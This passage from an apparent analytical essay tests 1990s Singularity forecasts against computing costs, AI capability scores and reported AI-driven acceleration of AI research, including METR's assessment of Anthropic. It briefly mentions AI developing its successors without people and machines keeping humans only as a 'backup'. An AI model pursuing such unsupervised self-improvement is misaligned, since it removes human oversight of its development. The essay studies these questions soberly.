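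Vinge wrote that he himself had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and that a thinker who denies having a bias is "at least self-deceiving". Yudkowsky's comment had moved him, but he noticed that it presented the Singularity as both good and inevitable. He observed that many successful ideologies had used that combination, whether or not their claims were true, and added that sometimes they are.

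The novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long line of people who had expected knowledge to lift humanity to a higher state, including Marxists, eugenicists and 1950s enthusiasts who promised nuclear energy "too cheap to meter". Each failed prediction is some evidence against the next, though how much depends on whether the predictions rest on similar grounds. Brin still thought a Singularity highly likely. He saw the alternatives as self-destruction or a retreat into a more traditional society, and called them "too awful to accept". That is a reason to hope for a Singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely.

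Vinge's own remedy was to compare events, as they happened, with the scenarios, and he suggested signs to look for. If the Singularity was coming, people would increasingly describe the most powerful computer systems in biological terms rather than as engineered software, perhaps within ten or fifteen years. The best research groups would stop running short of scientists and engineers. Lasting technological unemployment, which he had predicted in 1993, would be another sign.

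## Have the forecasts behind the dates come true?

World population stopped following its curve decades ago, but the forecasts of the 1990s were also about machines. The Extropians' FAQ predicted that by about 2030 the cost of an engineer would buy as much raw computing power as a brain has, and Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030. Many of their readers also expected machines to speed up research on improving machines. By late 2026, the hardware had arrived roughly on time. Superhuman intelligence had not arrived, though AI was already speeding up AI research.

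### Does an engineer's cost now buy a brain's worth of computing?

Krieger and colleagues estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁷ bits a second. We can repeat their calculation with Nvidia's B200, a chip that companies use to train and run AI models. It can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which is 3.6 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. Suppose, in round figures, that a complete server with eight of these chips costs $500,000 and that an American software engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year with overheads. The money spent on the engineer in a year would then buy two-fifths of a server, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ bits a second.

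So the cost of one engineer now buys enough computing to pass the FAQ's threshold, but only just. If the server cost $600,000, the same money would buy slightly less than 10¹⁷. That hardly affects the date, because a factor of two shifts it by only about two years. On these assumptions, the computing that one engineer's cost can buy has risen about 58,000-fold since 1998, doubling every 21 months, and it passed the threshold about four years early.

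The result depends much more on how bits are counted. In the FAQ's calculation, a chip handles one 64-bit number per clock tick. An AI chip does thousands of small calculations at once, and its makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The table shows what $200,000 buys under different ways of counting.

| What the money buys | What counts | Bits a second | Share of 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
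| 100 ordinary PCs with eight 5 GHz cores | 64 bits per core at each tick | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3% |
| Two-fifths of a B200 server | 64-bit arithmetic | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 8% |
| Two-fifths of a B200 server | 8-bit arithmetic | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 115% |

The row for ordinary PCs follows the FAQ most literally, and by that measure the forecast is failing badly. PCs would need another 17 years to reach the threshold at one doubling every two years. AI chips using 64-bit arithmetic would reach it in about 2033. But the 8-bit count seems to me the fairest way to compare brains with AI programs, because the FAQ allowed only one bit for each firing at a synapse and AI programs run well on 8-bit numbers.

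Vinge had written that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s if machines could not help with design. Clock speeds did level off a few years later, but the trend survived because designers put more and more processors on each chip, and the price of computing kept falling. The FAQ correctly notes that parallel processing can largely overcome the limits of a single processor.

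Moravec expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach human level by 2030. By his lower estimate, that would take ten trillion operations a second, and hardware that fast arrived long ago. In 2017 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for video games that could do about eleven trillion. It cost about $700, although a complete PC cost more.

The FAQ also predicted that the total brain-power of people and computers would start to jump once computing was cheap enough. By the FAQ's own measure, this has not happened. Matching 8.3 billion human brains at 10¹⁷ bits a second each would take about 23 billion B200s, and Nvidia has sold millions of chips of this kind. The price calculation also leaves out the cost of training. Companies train a large AI model on many thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the hardware they could buy for the cost of one engineer could run a capable model but could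 not have trained it.

### Has anyone created superhuman intelligence?

Vinge forecast that within thirty years, by 2023, people would have the means to create a superhuman intelligence. None existed by then or by November 2026, but nobody can be sure whether people have the means until someone succeeds. His outer date of 2030 is easier to test because it refers to the actual creation of such an intelligence.

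AI systems have nevertheless become very capable. One test asks a system to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that scores on this test rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. It also cites a result from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview this was at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could measure.

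Stanford HAI (2026) notes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months. But a high score shows only that a system can do the kind of task in the test, and test writers prefer tasks with answers they can check. A superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense could make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, agreed with much of a later METR assessment. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the assessment concluded, among other things, that AI cannot yet make such contributions on its own.

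### Vinge's own checks on his forecast

In a 2007 talk, Vinge described the signs of an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which bad software ends the demand for faster hardware. Programmers would keep writing software by ordinary engineering, and attempts at total automation would fail spectacularly. He observed that human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. People would end up with excellent entertainment, and with huge databases that no software could use properly.

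Most of these signs now point the other way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's programming tool accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It also reports that GitHub is struggling to add capacity fast enough. The 80 per cent in the title is Anthropic's own figure.

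Software has also improved faster than hardware by at least one measure, the opposite of what Vinge feared. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by half about every nine months. This measures the computing needed to reach an old and modest standard, so it is weaker evidence of how hard new abilities are to achieve.

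One of his signs did appear. He thought nobody would manage to build general-purpose nanotechnological assemblers without strong AI, and nobody has built one. The FAQ's guess that such machines would arrive in 20 or 25 years, by about 2020, was wrong.

Vinge also imagined what might follow an Age of Failed Dreams. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives countries back to nuclear confrontation, which ends in one "bad afternoon". In "The Golden Age", education and communication help a smaller population live well for thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", which he found the most plausible of these futures, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best protection. He began the talk by saying that he still thought a Singularity more likely.

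Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that the Singularity was still on schedule, and he kept the range of 2005 to 2030. He noted that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projections, but he counted the broad range of projects that might lead to a Singularity among the strongest arguments for expecting one. He named driverless cars and machine translation as fields to watch, and both have since become products that ordinary people use. He admitted that people knew no more about life after the Singularity than they had in 1993.

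Vinge's favourite comparison for the Singularity had been the rise of humankind, but he now thought it might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. Many new kinds of mind might emerge, unless the earliest ones blocked the rest. He also hoped that machines would keep people around as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster.

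### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence on whether machines are improving machines comes from inside AI companies, and much of it is self-reported. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

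Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time. Anthropic based the ratings on its own records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

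The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If AI led every routine task but none of the difficult ones, the score could be high while the pace of progress hardly changed.

METR tried to measure the speed itself, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

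Anthropic's own estimates were lower. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's account of its tests of the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That falls short of a clear doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released.

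METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Without AI's contribution, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. But METR considered its estimates very uncertain and thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

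Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. If AI makes 52 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did that 52 per cent instantly, the job would go only about 2.1 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, people now have to review code faster than they comfortably can.

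### Does the loop sustain itself?

A twofold speed-up could happen once, with progress then continuing steadily at the new pace. Cunningham and his co-authors ask when it would instead lead to further speed-ups. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power used for training stay fixed.

In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for still better ones in two ways. Existing discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The model expresses each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

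total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on AI capability)

Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. In the earlier equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*¹⁺ᵃ, the total is 1 + *a*, so *a* must be above zero. For example, a hypothetical direct effect of 0.4 and indirect effects of 0.8 and 0.5 give a total of 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful for research, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

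Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, but the loop would need it to become four times as productive. They therefore conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they also found that the gain per point was rising.

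In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call this calculation a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate of 9 per cent also relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which have the same weaknesses as the staff surveys.

METR's later result does not settle the question, because computing power was not held fixed during the period it studied but kept growing at its usual pace. Shortages of data, experimental computing or human judgement could also weaken the loop early on. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction and repeated effort will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

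### What do people expect now?

Forecasters now usually give dates for a particular kind of machine, and few forecast "the Singularity" as the FAQ defined it. This makes their forecasts easier to check but harder to compare with the forecast of 2035.

| Forecast or target | Date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians' FAQ | about 2035 | The near edge of the period of fastest progress |
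| thezvi, 2026 | possibly before the end of 2027 | AI develops its successor without people |
| OpenAI's target | March 2028 | An AI researcher advances work on deep learning and alignment |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI |
| Sutton, 2015 | 2040 | An even chance that human-level AI exists |

The 2027 date comes from what thezvi calls a naive extrapolation of METR's findings, and he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. OpenAI's date is a company's goal for its own product, so it is not a neutral forecast. The dates for Kurzweil and Sutton come from AI Impacts' list.

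Four of these dates fall within eight years of 2035, but that does not confirm the 2035 forecast. Human-level AI could exist for years before anyone made a superhuman mind, and a research system that works without people might still improve slowly. So someone could expect all the machines in the table to arrive on time and still expect the fastest progress in 2035, 2060 or later.

### How much credit would a correct date deserve?

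If something like the Singularity does begin around 2035, that wouldn't necessarily mean Eder and the FAQ had a good method. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives a reason for caution. It covers 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 by experts and 33 by other people. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, usually the midpoint if the author had given a range.

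The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. About a third of them expected AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This suggests that many people choose a date that is close enough to be interesting but far enough away that they won't soon be embarrassed if they are wrong. The failed predictions are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then.

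Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of it.

Under the midpoint rule, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 counts as 2017, which was 24 years away when he wrote and so falls inside the usual cluster. Eder's 2035 was about forty years away and falls outside it, perhaps because he calculated a date instead of choosing one that felt right.

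Armstrong and Sotala mention Eder's post as an example of a "Moore's law hence AI" argument. They distinguish "grind", steady work that people can often schedule, from insight, which people cannot schedule. Extrapolating from hardware is reasonable if AI needs only grind, but the forecaster has to show that AI needs no new insights. This step is often missing, including from the FAQ.

Some forecasts would also come true by luck. If 95 people spread their guesses evenly over a century, nine or ten would be within five years of the right answer, whatever methods they used. A forecaster therefore earns more credit for intermediate claims that come true for the stated reasons than for a correct date. The FAQ deserves some credit for predicting how the price of computing would fall over three decades, provided one accepts 8-bit arithmetic. Eder's population argument did not hold up, so he would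 earn no credit for it even if his date turns out to be right.
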